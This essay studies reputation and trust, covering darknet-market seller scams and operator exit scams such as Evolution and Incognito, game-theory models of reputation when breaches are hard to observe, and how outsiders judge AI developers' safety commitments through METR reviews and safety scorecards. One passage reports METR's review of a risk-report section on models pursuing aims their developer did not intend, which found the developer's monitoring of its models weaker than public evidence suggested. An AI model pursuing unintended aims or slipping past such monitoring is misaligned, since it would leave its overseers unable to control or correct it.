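Espinosa (2019), in *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets*, analyzed all the offers published on the Hansa market on one day in March 2017 and estimated that a randomly chosen seller would send the order with a probability of just over 83%, on average, for three types of drugs. That leaves a risk of up to 17%, many times the rate of scam complaints in the other study.

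Both figures could be right, because buyers don't pick sellers at random. If 17 sellers in 100 never deliver, but each makes one sale for every 20 that an honest seller makes, only 1% of orders go missing. A rating system can protect buyers by directing them away from sellers who cheat, without making any seller more honest. Espinosa warns that the estimated effect of reputation could be too high, because sellers differ in ways the data don't show, or too low, because markets that work well may attract more scammers.

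Buyers did respond to ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues followed 5,094 sellers and compared each seller's good and bad months. When the share of negative ratings rose by ten percentage points, sales fell by about 20% the next month. A seller whose average share of negative ratings was ten points higher was also about 17 points more likely to leave before the market closed. As on eBay, we can't tell from this whether complaints drove the sellers out or whether sellers who meant to leave stopped sending orders.

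A good rating was also worth money. *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus* found that better-trusted sellers on a more recent market charged more for methamphetamine, cocaine and ketamine. Klein and Leffler would call that extra income the premium that keeps a seller honest.

Drug buyers may also have been cheated less often online than on the street. American undercover police who bought drugs between 1981 and 2003 were cheated in 8.2% of heroin purchases and 7.2% of cocaine purchases. Between 0.9% and 3.2% of online heroin sales got negative ratings, as did between 1.4% and 3.8% of online cocaine sales. Bhaskar and colleagues think the true gap is larger, since many online complaints were about late parcels. But the police tested their purchases in a laboratory, while an ordinary buyer might not notice that a drug was weak. The online ratings may therefore understate how often buyers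 were cheated.

### Escrow and the theft at Evolution

Escrow, as well as ratings, gave sellers a reason to deliver. On most darknet markets, the site's operator can hold the buyer's payment and pass it to the seller when the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. A seller who doesn't send the goods should not be paid, so even a dishonest seller has little to gain by cheating. Delivery under escrow is therefore weak evidence that a seller would deliver without it.

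Sellers with good reputations could often persuade buyers to "finalise early", which means releasing the payment from escrow before the goods arrive. These sellers had earned their ratings at least partly on sales where escrow left them little to steal. Buyers then took those ratings as a reason to give up the protection of escrow.

Escrow also requires buyers and sellers to trust the operator with everyone's money. When the operator closes the site and keeps the money, users call it an exit scam. Evolution, among the best-known cases, opened in January 2014 and, as Motherboard reported, became popular by promising less fraud through its central escrow system. It became the largest market after police closed Silk Road 2.0 that November. Its drug sales rose from $5.0 million in October 2014 to $12.8 million in February 2015.

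In mid-March 2015, the operators, known as Verto and Kimble, began delaying withdrawals. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a news site about computer crime, reported that the operators blamed a rush of large requests and promised to fix the problem within 24 hours. Before the 24 hours were up, the market and its discussion forum had vanished. Some sellers put the loss at more than $12 million, and Digital Citizens Alliance (2015), in *Illegal Drug Market Operators' Scam Sends Shockwaves Across DarkNet*, put it at up to $15 million, but outsiders could not check either figure.

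Evolution had one of the lowest complaint rates of the five markets, half that of Agora, whose operators let everyone withdraw their money. Buyers rated the sellers, and those ratings contained no information about what Evolution's operators, Verto and Kimble, would do.

### When an operator gains by leaving

Evolution was selling more than $4 million of drugs a week when it closed. If it charged a 5% commission, as a later market called Incognito did, it was earning about $200,000 a week and would have needed about 60 weeks to earn $12 million from commissions. It had been open for about 61 weeks. The police had closed Silk Road after 139 weeks and Silk Road 2.0 after 52, so an operator could easily have expected to last less than 60 weeks.

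More generally, suppose an operator holds *w* weeks' worth of sales and charges a commission of *f*. Taking the money pays better than staying open if he expects to last for fewer than

*w* / *f* weeks.

At Evolution, *w* was about 3 and *f* perhaps 0.05, which gives the threshold of 60 weeks. The size of the market doesn't affect this threshold, because a market ten times as large holds ten times as much money but also earns ten times as much commission. Halving every loan made no difference to Cabral's borrower for much the same reason. An operator can raise *w* by delaying withdrawals while deposits continue to arrive. If *w* reaches 4, the threshold rises to 80 weeks. Running costs and the danger of prison also make leaving more attractive.

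A sudden rush of customers also makes stealing more tempting if the operator doubts the rush will last. When police closed Silk Road in October 2013, many of its sellers moved to two smaller markets, Sheep Marketplace and Black Market Reloaded. Sheep's drug listings nearly doubled in 13 days, and the next month it disappeared with its users' money. Black Market Reloaded also closed because it couldn't handle the traffic, but its operator announced the closure in advance and gave users time to withdraw their money. Months of ordinary trading had not shown users whether either operator would steal from them when given the chance.

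Exit scams were common among operators. The list of English-language markets in the paper by Bhaskar and colleagues gives closing dates for 83:

| Reason for closing | Number of markets |
|---|---|
| Exit scam | 37 |
| Voluntary closure | 24 |
| Hacking | 10 |
| Police action | 7 |
| Unknown | 5 |

Of the 13 markets that had been open for at least a year, 5 ended in exit scams, compared with 32 of the other 70. An operator who had left the money alone for a year was therefore not much safer than a new one, though 13 markets is a small sample and the reason for closing is unknown for 4 of them. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) describes Wall Street Market, which had a clean record of nearly three years when, according to an American criminal complaint, its three operators took all the money in escrow and in users' accounts.

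These figures are much less alarming for a buyer making a single purchase. If a market lasts a year with steady sales and holds each payment in escrow for two weeks, an exit scam takes about one payment in 26. With a 45% chance that the market ends in an exit scam, the buyer's risk is under 2% per order.

This may be one reason why the theft at Evolution did so little to discourage people. The day before Evolution closed, as Bhaskar and colleagues date it, the main darknet markets had nearly 42,000 drug listings in total, almost half of them on Evolution. Five weeks later, without Evolution, they had 43,622. Many users moved to Nucleus, which became the largest market and then stole from them too.

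Sellers could take their reputations with them when they moved to another market. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020) conclude in *Reputation transferability across contexts* that this encourages sellers to stay honest, because a good name remains valuable after a market closes. Otherwise every seller would have a reason to cheat whenever a closure seemed near, as a firm does in its last year. A market operator who steals the deposits can't use his old name again, but he may have enough money not to need it.

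### Incognito and Abacus

Exit scams have continued. Incognito Market operated from October 2020 to March 2024 and sold more than $105 million of drugs through over 1,800 sellers. Users kept their money in the site's own "bank", and the operator, Rui-Siang Lin, stole at least $1 million of it when he closed the market (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026, *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*). He had made more than $6 million in profit since the market began, so the theft equaled about seven months of his average profit.

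Lin also threatened to publish users' transaction histories unless they paid him, exploiting the incriminating information they had trusted him with as well as their money. TRM Labs' *Operator of Incognito Market Sentenced to 30 Years* mentions that withdrawals failed before the market shut down, as they had at Evolution.

When an online market disappears, it can be hard to tell whether its operators stole the money or the police shut it down. Abacus Market went offline in July 2025, less than a month after police had seized a rival. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* judged that the operators had probably taken the money, but could not rule out a secret police seizure.

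### Taking the money out of the operator's hands

Bitcoin allows a form of escrow in which the market's operator doesn't hold the money. The buyer sends the payment to an address with three keys, one each for the buyer, the seller and the operator. Any two keys can release the money. If the sale goes well, the buyer and the seller release it to the seller. If they disagree, the operator sides with one of them. An operator who disappears has only one key, so he can't take the money by himself.

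Of the four later markets in the table, only Evolution claimed to offer this "multi-signature" system, and few of its customers seem to have used it. A reader signing himself Nicholas Weaver gave two likely reasons in a comment on the KrebsOnSecurity article. The system made Bitcoin even more awkward to use, and it left a public record linking the buyer's payment directly to the seller, so police who identified one of them could trace the other. The system also fails if an operator secretly runs a seller's account, because the operator then has two of the three keys and can take the buyer's money.

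A market can also require each seller to post a bond, a deposit that he forfeits if he cheats. If the cable seller could make $12,000 by not shipping the laptops and his future business were worth $5,000, a bond of at least $7,000 would keep him honest. But few honest newcomers could afford that much, and an operator who holds the bonds can steal them too. Bonds of $1,000 from each of Incognito's sellers would have given Lin another $1.8 million to steal.

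Incognito charged sellers an admission fee instead. Honest sellers don't get the fee back either, so it deters a seller from cheating only if he would want to return under a new name and would have to pay again.

Weighting ratings by the value of each sale would make a reputation built on small sales less useful, but only after the first complaint about a large one. The cable seller has delivered $1,000 of goods, so a complaint about an undelivered $600 laptop would lower his score to 62.5%. Until then, his score is perfect with or without weighting. Buyers who order before that complaint would learn more from the size of his largest delivered order, which was $5.

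Sellers can fake large orders too, by buying from themselves through other accounts. The main cost is the commission, so at 5% a fake $600 sale costs $30. Escrow is harder to get around, because a real buyer has to confirm that the goods arrived. A site with a trustworthy operator could let established sellers collect payment before delivery on orders of their usual size, and require escrow for anything much larger.

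## When breaches are hard to see: deniable lapses and reputations that fade

A darknet buyer whose parcel never arrives usually can't tell whether the seller kept the money or customs officers took the drugs. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that observers see only a noisy sign of what a player did, so they can mistake a breach for bad luck or bad luck for a breach. The chain store's rivals and Sobel's receiver don't face this problem, because they see every breach.

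### A forecaster who lies and is believed again

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial markets. A company insider or market guru can mislead investors with an announcement and profit when the price moves. His private information is sometimes wrong, so investors who lose money on his forecast don't know whether he lied or made an honest mistake. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

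Suppose a guru predicts every month whether a share will rise or fall, and his private information is right 80% of the time. An honest guru always passes it on. An opportunist reverses it one time in four, so his forecasts are right only 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). Investors know these figures and start out 50% sure that he is honest. Then he makes a wrong forecast. An honest guru does this 20% of the time and an opportunist 35% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the chance that he is honest falls to

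(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 36%.

Three correct forecasts in a row bring it back to 52%. In Sobel's model, one lie would have cut it to zero permanently.

A lie damages the guru's reputation less when his information is noisier. The last column below shows how much lower investors' belief will be, on average, if he lies this month than if he tells the truth.

| How often his information is right | Belief after a wrong forecast | Belief after a right forecast | Average cost of one lie |
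|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 57% | 57 points |
| 80% | 36% | 55% | 11 points |
| 60% | 47% | 52% | 1 point |

A guru who is right only 60% of the time can lie with little damage to his reputation, though investors also have less reason to act on what he says.

Because the fear of exposure deters so little here, Benabou and Laroque suggest that the law may have to restrict insiders' trading when outsiders can't easily check whether the insiders are truthful. A guru who can't trade has much less to gain from a false forecast, whatever his type.

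### How much a patient opportunist can earn

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989, 1992) worked out how much a firm can gain if others think it might be the committed type. An example from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) helps explain their result. Each year a firm decides whether to take care, and a new customer decides whether to trust it. The firm's payoff comes first in the payoffs below.

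| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always earns 1 more by being careless, and a customer trusts it only if the chance that it will be careful is at least one half. So in a single year, an opportunist is careless, the customer doesn't trust it, and each gets 1. A firm that everyone knew to be committed would earn 2.

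Fudenberg and Levine proved that if customers see any chance that the firm is committed, a patient enough opportunist can count on earning nearly 2 a year on average in every equilibrium of the game.

The 1989 paper deals with conduct that everyone can see. An opportunist can always copy the committed type. As in the chain-store example, the belief that a firm is committed at least doubles each time it takes care without being trusted. If that belief starts at 10%, the firm goes without trust for at most three years and then earns 2 a year forever. Its average payoff is at least 1.94 if it values next year's money at 99% of this year's, and at least 1.46 if it values it at 90%.

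The 1992 paper allows for noise. Suppose customers see only whether results are good or bad, and a careful firm gets good results 90% of the time and a careless firm 50%. If the firm copies the committed type every year, customers will eventually predict its results almost as if they knew it was committed, and will trust it accordingly. How long this takes depends on how doubtful customers were at first and how noisy the results are, but not on the firm's patience, so the wait matters little to a sufficiently patient firm.

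Customers' doubt about the firm's type even helps the opportunist. If they were certain it was an opportunist, it could average at most 1.75 a year with this much noise, according to a formula in the paper by Cripps and colleagues. To give the firm a reason to take care, customers would have to withdraw some trust after bad results, which even a careful firm has one year in ten.

### Why the reputation fades anyway

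Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved a result that seems to contradict this. If monitoring is imperfect and the firm is an opportunist, customers' belief that it is committed falls towards zero in the long run, with probability 1, in every equilibrium. The theorem assumes that any result is possible whether the firm keeps or breaks its promise, that customers could learn how a firm habitually behaves from a long enough run of results, and that a fully trusted firm would gain in the short run by breaking its promise.

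To see why, suppose customers were sure that even an opportunist would take care this year. They would blame a bad result on bad luck, and their belief about the firm wouldn't change. But then the firm would lose nothing by being careless, so it wouldn't take care. An opportunist whose conduct depends only on its current reputation must therefore be careless at least some of the time. Its results will be slightly worse than a committed firm's, and customers who see enough results will notice.

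A good reputation also makes each lapse less damaging. If customers expect an opportunist to take care 80% of the time, one bad result lowers their belief that the firm is not an opportunist from 50% to 36%, but from 95% only to 91%. A firm that nearly everyone trusts can therefore lapse occasionally, though the lapses gradually erode that trust. If customers could see every lapse, fear of the first could keep the firm honest for ever. Reputation is powerful in Kreps and Wilson's model because it is this fragile, and noise makes it less so.

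The two theorems are compatible because they apply to different stretches of time. Fudenberg and Levine ask how patient a firm must be, given some initial doubt about it, to do nearly as well as a committed firm. Cripps and colleagues hold the firm's patience fixed and study what eventually happens to its reputation. If a firm values next year's money at 99% of this year's, its earnings after year 300 make up only 5% of the value of all its future earnings. Judged from the beginning, it could lose its reputation in year 300 and still do nearly as well as a committed firm.

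The theorem doesn't specify how long customers will have to wait. Suppose a guru's information is right 80% of the time and he lies one time in four. Investors who start out 50% sure that he is honest typically need about 48 forecasts to become 95% sure that he isn't, which takes four years at one forecast a month. If his information is right only 60% of the time, they need about 570 forecasts, or 48 years. If it is right 80% of the time but he lies only one time in twenty, they need nearly 1,100, or about 90 years. In Benabou and Laroque's model, investors' belief that the opportunist is honest keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so they never fully find him out.

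Customers may still trust a firm after it has lost its reputation in this narrow sense. Once they are nearly certain that the firm is an opportunist, it and its customers behave much as they would if its type had been public from the start. In the example, the firm could be careless and customers distrustful every year. Customers could also trust the firm after good results and hold back after bad ones, with the firm taking care often enough to make this worthwhile.

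Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) show in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* that a firm's reputation can fade even when the firm doesn't know what others think of it.

### Short memories

Customers in these models remember everything, and the firm's type never changes. Reputations last much longer in later papers that drop one of these assumptions.

Mehmet Ekmekci's *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (2011) considers a website that shows buyers a rating with a limited number of levels instead of the seller's full history. Buyers never see enough evidence to be certain about the seller, so each new result still changes their belief and the seller has a reason to stay careful. Suppose that buyers start out thinking there is a 50% chance the seller is committed, see only the last three results, and expect an opportunist to take care 80% of the time. Their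 estimate will always be between 15% and 57%, even after a thousand sales. Ekmekci shows that with a well-designed rating system, a patient seller can go on earning nearly as much as a committed one indefinitely.

A firm can also exploit its reputation more than once if customers see only its recent past. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011), Qingmin Liu assumes that customers have to pay to look up a firm's past, so they don't look back very far. In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz assume that customers see only the most recent periods. In both models, an opportunistic firm behaves well until its last breach has dropped out of the record, exploits the trust this brings, and then repeats the cycle.

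Suppose customers can see the last four years of a firm's record. An opportunist cheats once, behaves well for four years and then cheats again, so its record is clean one year in five. If half of all firms are committed, a customer who finds a clean record can be 83% sure the firm is committed. In the other 17% of cases, the firm is an opportunist about to cheat. A firm that cheated two years ago may therefore be safer to deal with this year than one with a clean record. Customers know it is an opportunist, but they also know it is behaving well to clear its record. Liu and Skrzypacz call this growing trust in a known opportunist a bubble.

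With a nine-year memory, a clean record would make customers 91% sure, provided opportunists still thought it worth waiting nine years. But a longer memory isn't always better for customers. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Harry Pei (2024) studies buyers who know how many times a seller cheated in a recent stretch, but not in what order. If the stretch is long, one breach among many honest sales looks like an exception, and buyers may keep buying. In Pei's model, buyers get close to the best possible outcome in every equilibrium only if their memory is short enough.

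### New leaders

Cripps and colleagues interpret their theorem to mean that a model of lasting reputations must continually renew uncertainty about the player's type. Christopher Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006) does this by having a government sometimes switch between trustworthy and opportunistic without the public seeing the change. Opportunistic governments betray the public at unpredictable times, and afterwards trust returns only gradually.

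Suppose an opportunistic government has a 5% chance each year of becoming trustworthy, and a trustworthy one has a 2% chance of becoming opportunistic. Right after a betrayal, the public is certain that the government is opportunistic. Even if the public learns nothing from the government's later conduct, it should put the chance that the government is trustworthy at 5% after one year and 37% after ten. Good reputations fade in the same way. A government known to be trustworthy today has only an 85% chance of being trustworthy in ten years.

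The assumption that a firm's type can change suits companies whose chief executives, boards and main investors change. A promise that a firm kept at great cost ten years ago is good evidence about the people who ran it then, and weaker evidence about their successors. But new leaders have a reason to prove themselves that a firm with a settled reputation lacks. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* finds that a patient player can benefit from a reputation indefinitely if hidden changes of type are possible but rare.

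### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

Anyone can check whether an AI developer has published a safety framework and released the reports it promised. Outsiders can also test the models it sells. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic in March 2026, it drew partly on its own measurements of how long a task Anthropic's models could complete (METR 2026). Outsiders find it much harder to see whether a safeguard inside the company works, or how close a model is to a threshold that would require new ones.

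Outsiders learn little from the absence of visible accidents. Suppose a developer that keeps its safeguards in place has a 1% chance each year of an accident that the public notices, and one that neglects them has a 3% chance. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that the safeguards are in place would be only 55% confident after ten years without such an accident. An accident would lower that confidence from 50% to 25%, which is far from proof of neglect.

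Outsiders therefore depend on the developer's own account and on reviewers with more access. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and gives METR versions with material that the public doesn't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the internal version of the August report's section on the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

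The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers couldn't check the report against the company's data. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

If a developer can veto the publication of a review, the absence of a review is hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer would approve 95% of developers with sound safeguards and 20% of the others. An outsider who thought a developer's safeguards were 50% likely to be sound would raise that to 83% after seeing a published approval, whether or not the developer could have blocked a bad verdict. But if developers do block bad verdicts, outsiders who see no review can't tell whether a reviewer found a problem or nobody asked for a review. The October review was critical in places and was still published, which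 counts in Anthropic's favour, though blocking it might also have embarrassed the company.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

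METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from the main benchmark index was 1.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. So some of the noise would remain even if the company published everything.

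The August report shows how much a company's wording of an uncertain estimate can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

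The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the call was. A cautious company or one that wanted its progress to look slower could have written it, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. The closeness mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

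Reviews can also correct the public record. After examining the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version, and promised to publish another review if the revision affected its opinion. But with one risk report in February and another in August, outsiders get few chances to learn. If each report were as informative as one of the guru's forecasts, outsiders would need 24 years to see 48 reports, and the company's leadership would probably have changed by then.

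METR saw more in its November assessment than it had in the spring, but readers could check less of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say which of its findings depended on the missing material. Redactions had mattered less in the spring, when METR studied a different question, the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

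In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

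A developer with nothing to hide would also keep commercial secrets from its rivals, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's type. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Rivals would not see that copy unless it leaked, so a second refusal would be harder to explain by competition alone.

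## Which kept AI safety commitments cost enough to tell developers apart

To learn a developer's type, outsiders need to find acts that an opportunist would not copy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies a similar problem, in which employers can't see how able an applicant is. Able applicants can prove their ability by getting a degree, but only if less able applicants would find the degree too hard to be worth the higher wage.

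Suppose graduates earn 40 more than other workers. If a degree costs an able person 20 in money and effort and a less able person 60, only able people get one, and employers can rely on it as a sign of ability. If it cost a less able person 30, everyone would get one, and employers would learn nothing from it. According to *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), a signal can separate two types of applicant only if the extra wage is at least what the signal costs the able type and at most what it costs the other. Even then, both types may still make the same choice. If employers believe that degrees say nothing about ability, they pay graduates no more than anyone else, and nobody gets a degree.

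For an AI developer, the reward is outsiders' trust, which may bring customers, staff and lighter regulation. A safety measure separates the two types if

cost to a committed developer < value of trust < cost to an opportunist.

Committed and uncommitted developers pay the same for staff and computing power, but a committed developer also values the safety they buy. Suppose trust is worth 50 to either type, and a committed developer values the extra safety itself at 30. Both types will adopt a measure that costs 40. Only the committed developer will adopt one that costs 60, because the value it places on safety reduces its net cost to 30, which is less than trust is worth. Neither will volunteer for one that costs 90. So only measures that cost between 50 and 80 tell the types apart.

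A committed type can decline to make the most expensive promises, so a developer that never makes them may still be committed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes the related point that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices in a competitive industry.

The range of costs that separates the types also changes as the company grows. If trust becomes worth 100, a measure that costs 60 no longer separates the types, because an opportunist will pay for it too.

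### Four ways to pay for a promise

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They differ in when the sender pays:

- *Tied hands*: the sender pays only if it breaks its word, as when a company publicly commits to testing its models.
- *Sunk costs*: the sender pays at the start and can't get the money back. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities.
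- *Instalment costs*: the sender goes on paying in the future, for instance by submitting to continuing checks on its AI systems.
- *Reducible costs*: the sender pays at the start but can recover some of the money later, depending on what it does. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Most AI safety promises burden a developer only if it later wants to break them, so making one reveals little about the developer. Suppose a developer would lose goodwill worth 100 by breaking a promise, and an opportunist sees a 20% chance that it will ever want to. Its expected loss from making the promise is then at most 20, so it will make the promise to gain trust worth 50. Outsiders learn that it is an opportunist only if it later stands to gain more than 100 by breaking the promise and does so.

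Commitments whose cost is spread over many years have a similar weakness. An opportunist that plans to break its commitments after two years pays for only two annual audits, and until then it looks just like a developer that will pay for twenty.

Reducible costs fit Spence's condition better. Suppose research on interpreting models costs 60, and a developer that uses the results to fix dangerous faults saves 40 later. That developer's net cost is 20, while one that only wants to advertise the research pays the full 60. Quek (2020) tested all four kinds of cost experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Each kind made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

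### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They searched what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question on which they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

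The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed a year later than the first companies and so had less time to act.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can tell their origin | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
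| Red-team models (have people try to make them misbehave) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The paper's abstract gives 17% for the commitment to secure them. The table's figure differs because Palantir gets full marks there but nothing in the abstract's count.

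The scores give only limited evidence that companies kept expensive promises least often. Half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, so they were counted as keeping the promise about marking such material without having to do anything. Among the eight that do make such models, the average was 84%. The low score for weight security may partly reflect secrecy, since a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves. Some neglected promises also seem inexpensive to keep, such as helping citizens understand the technology, for which no company got the point.

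Comparisons within a single commitment are more convincing. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also promotes the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for the government to examine their models directly, though all sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information. Red-teaming doesn't fit this pattern, because eight companies brought in outsiders and seven did it internally, even though outside testing is probably more expensive and more likely to embarrass the company.

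Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members may care more about safety, but they also have more staff to write reports and more to lose if governments or customers stop trusting them. An opportunist in their position would probably score well too.

### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

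Companies did best at sharing information and worst at "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling far more capable AI. With an A worth 4 and a C worth 2, the nine companies' grades average 1.6 for sharing information and 0.4 for existential safety. This gap fits the idea that companies neglect what is expensive, but a developer that spent heavily might still get a poor grade, because nobody yet knows how to control such AI reliably.

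Both studies rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose, and the index grades companies on good practice whether or not they promised it, so neither measures honesty directly.

### Commitments ranked by cost

Few companies publish what their safety measures cost, so the ranking below is approximate, and the last column is a judgement.

| Commitment | Who has kept it | Known cost | Would an opportunist keep it? |
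|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of the 20 companies that promised one in Seoul | Staff time | Yes |
| Publish system cards, which describe a new model and its test results | Leading developers, in varying detail | Staff time and some embarrassment | Yes, leaving out the worst results |
| Allow outside testing | Several developers, but rarely with full independence | Fees, delay and the risk of bad findings | Usually, if it can choose the testers |
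| Protect model weights | Hard to check; Anthropic has disclosed the most detail | At Anthropic, over 100 new controls | Partly, because the weights are valuable |
| Add safeguards that slow or restrict a product | Anthropic since 2025, among others | At first, about 24% more computing power to run a model | Often |
| Delay training or release | Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 | Lost sales and lost ground to rivals | Least often |

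At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. Cost is a poor explanation for failing to publish, so we learn more about a company from a missing framework than from a published one. Publication has since become even less informative about large developers, because California now requires it of them.

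A developer decides how much bad news to include in its system cards. An opportunistic developer would be unlikely to skip the card, since customers want to know what a model can do, but it could run few dangerous-capability tests and so have little to report.

Outside testing can hurt a developer if the testers are free to publish what they find. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found that almost no company had truly independent reviews of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their testers. Payment need not bias testers, but it gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing was complete only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing at that stage can still delay a public release, but it can't prevent harm from earlier use inside the company.

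The institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose how they do so. Even an opportunist would want to keep rivals from stealing a model that was expensive to train, so ordinary security is weak evidence of commitment to safety. Controls that slow down a company's own researchers, or that defend against governments willing to spend heavily on theft, would be stronger evidence.

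Delays come last in the table because a company that delays loses revenue while its rivals keep working. Promises to delay have also proved the least durable. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a lasting replacement.

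Companies can still delay a model without a binding pledge. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, and OpenAI shelved a finished model that autumn. Withholding a model doesn't always cause a large loss, because the company may still sell access to selected customers or use the model itself.

A promise unrelated to pausing can also be expensive to keep. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

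Few opportunists would choose a fight like that, although some might do so to win civilian customers and keep their staff. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss to keep limits on how others use its models. It is weaker evidence that the company would pause development, which would mean falling behind competitors in building better models.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

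On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's framework required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They fall in the middle of the cost ranking because they cost more than a report and much less than holding back the model.

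Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need AI Safety Level 3 protections, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the decision to apply them precautionary. But the document also explains that Anthropic's framework required them unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. To avoid the new safeguards, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or argue that the model was clearly safe enough without them.

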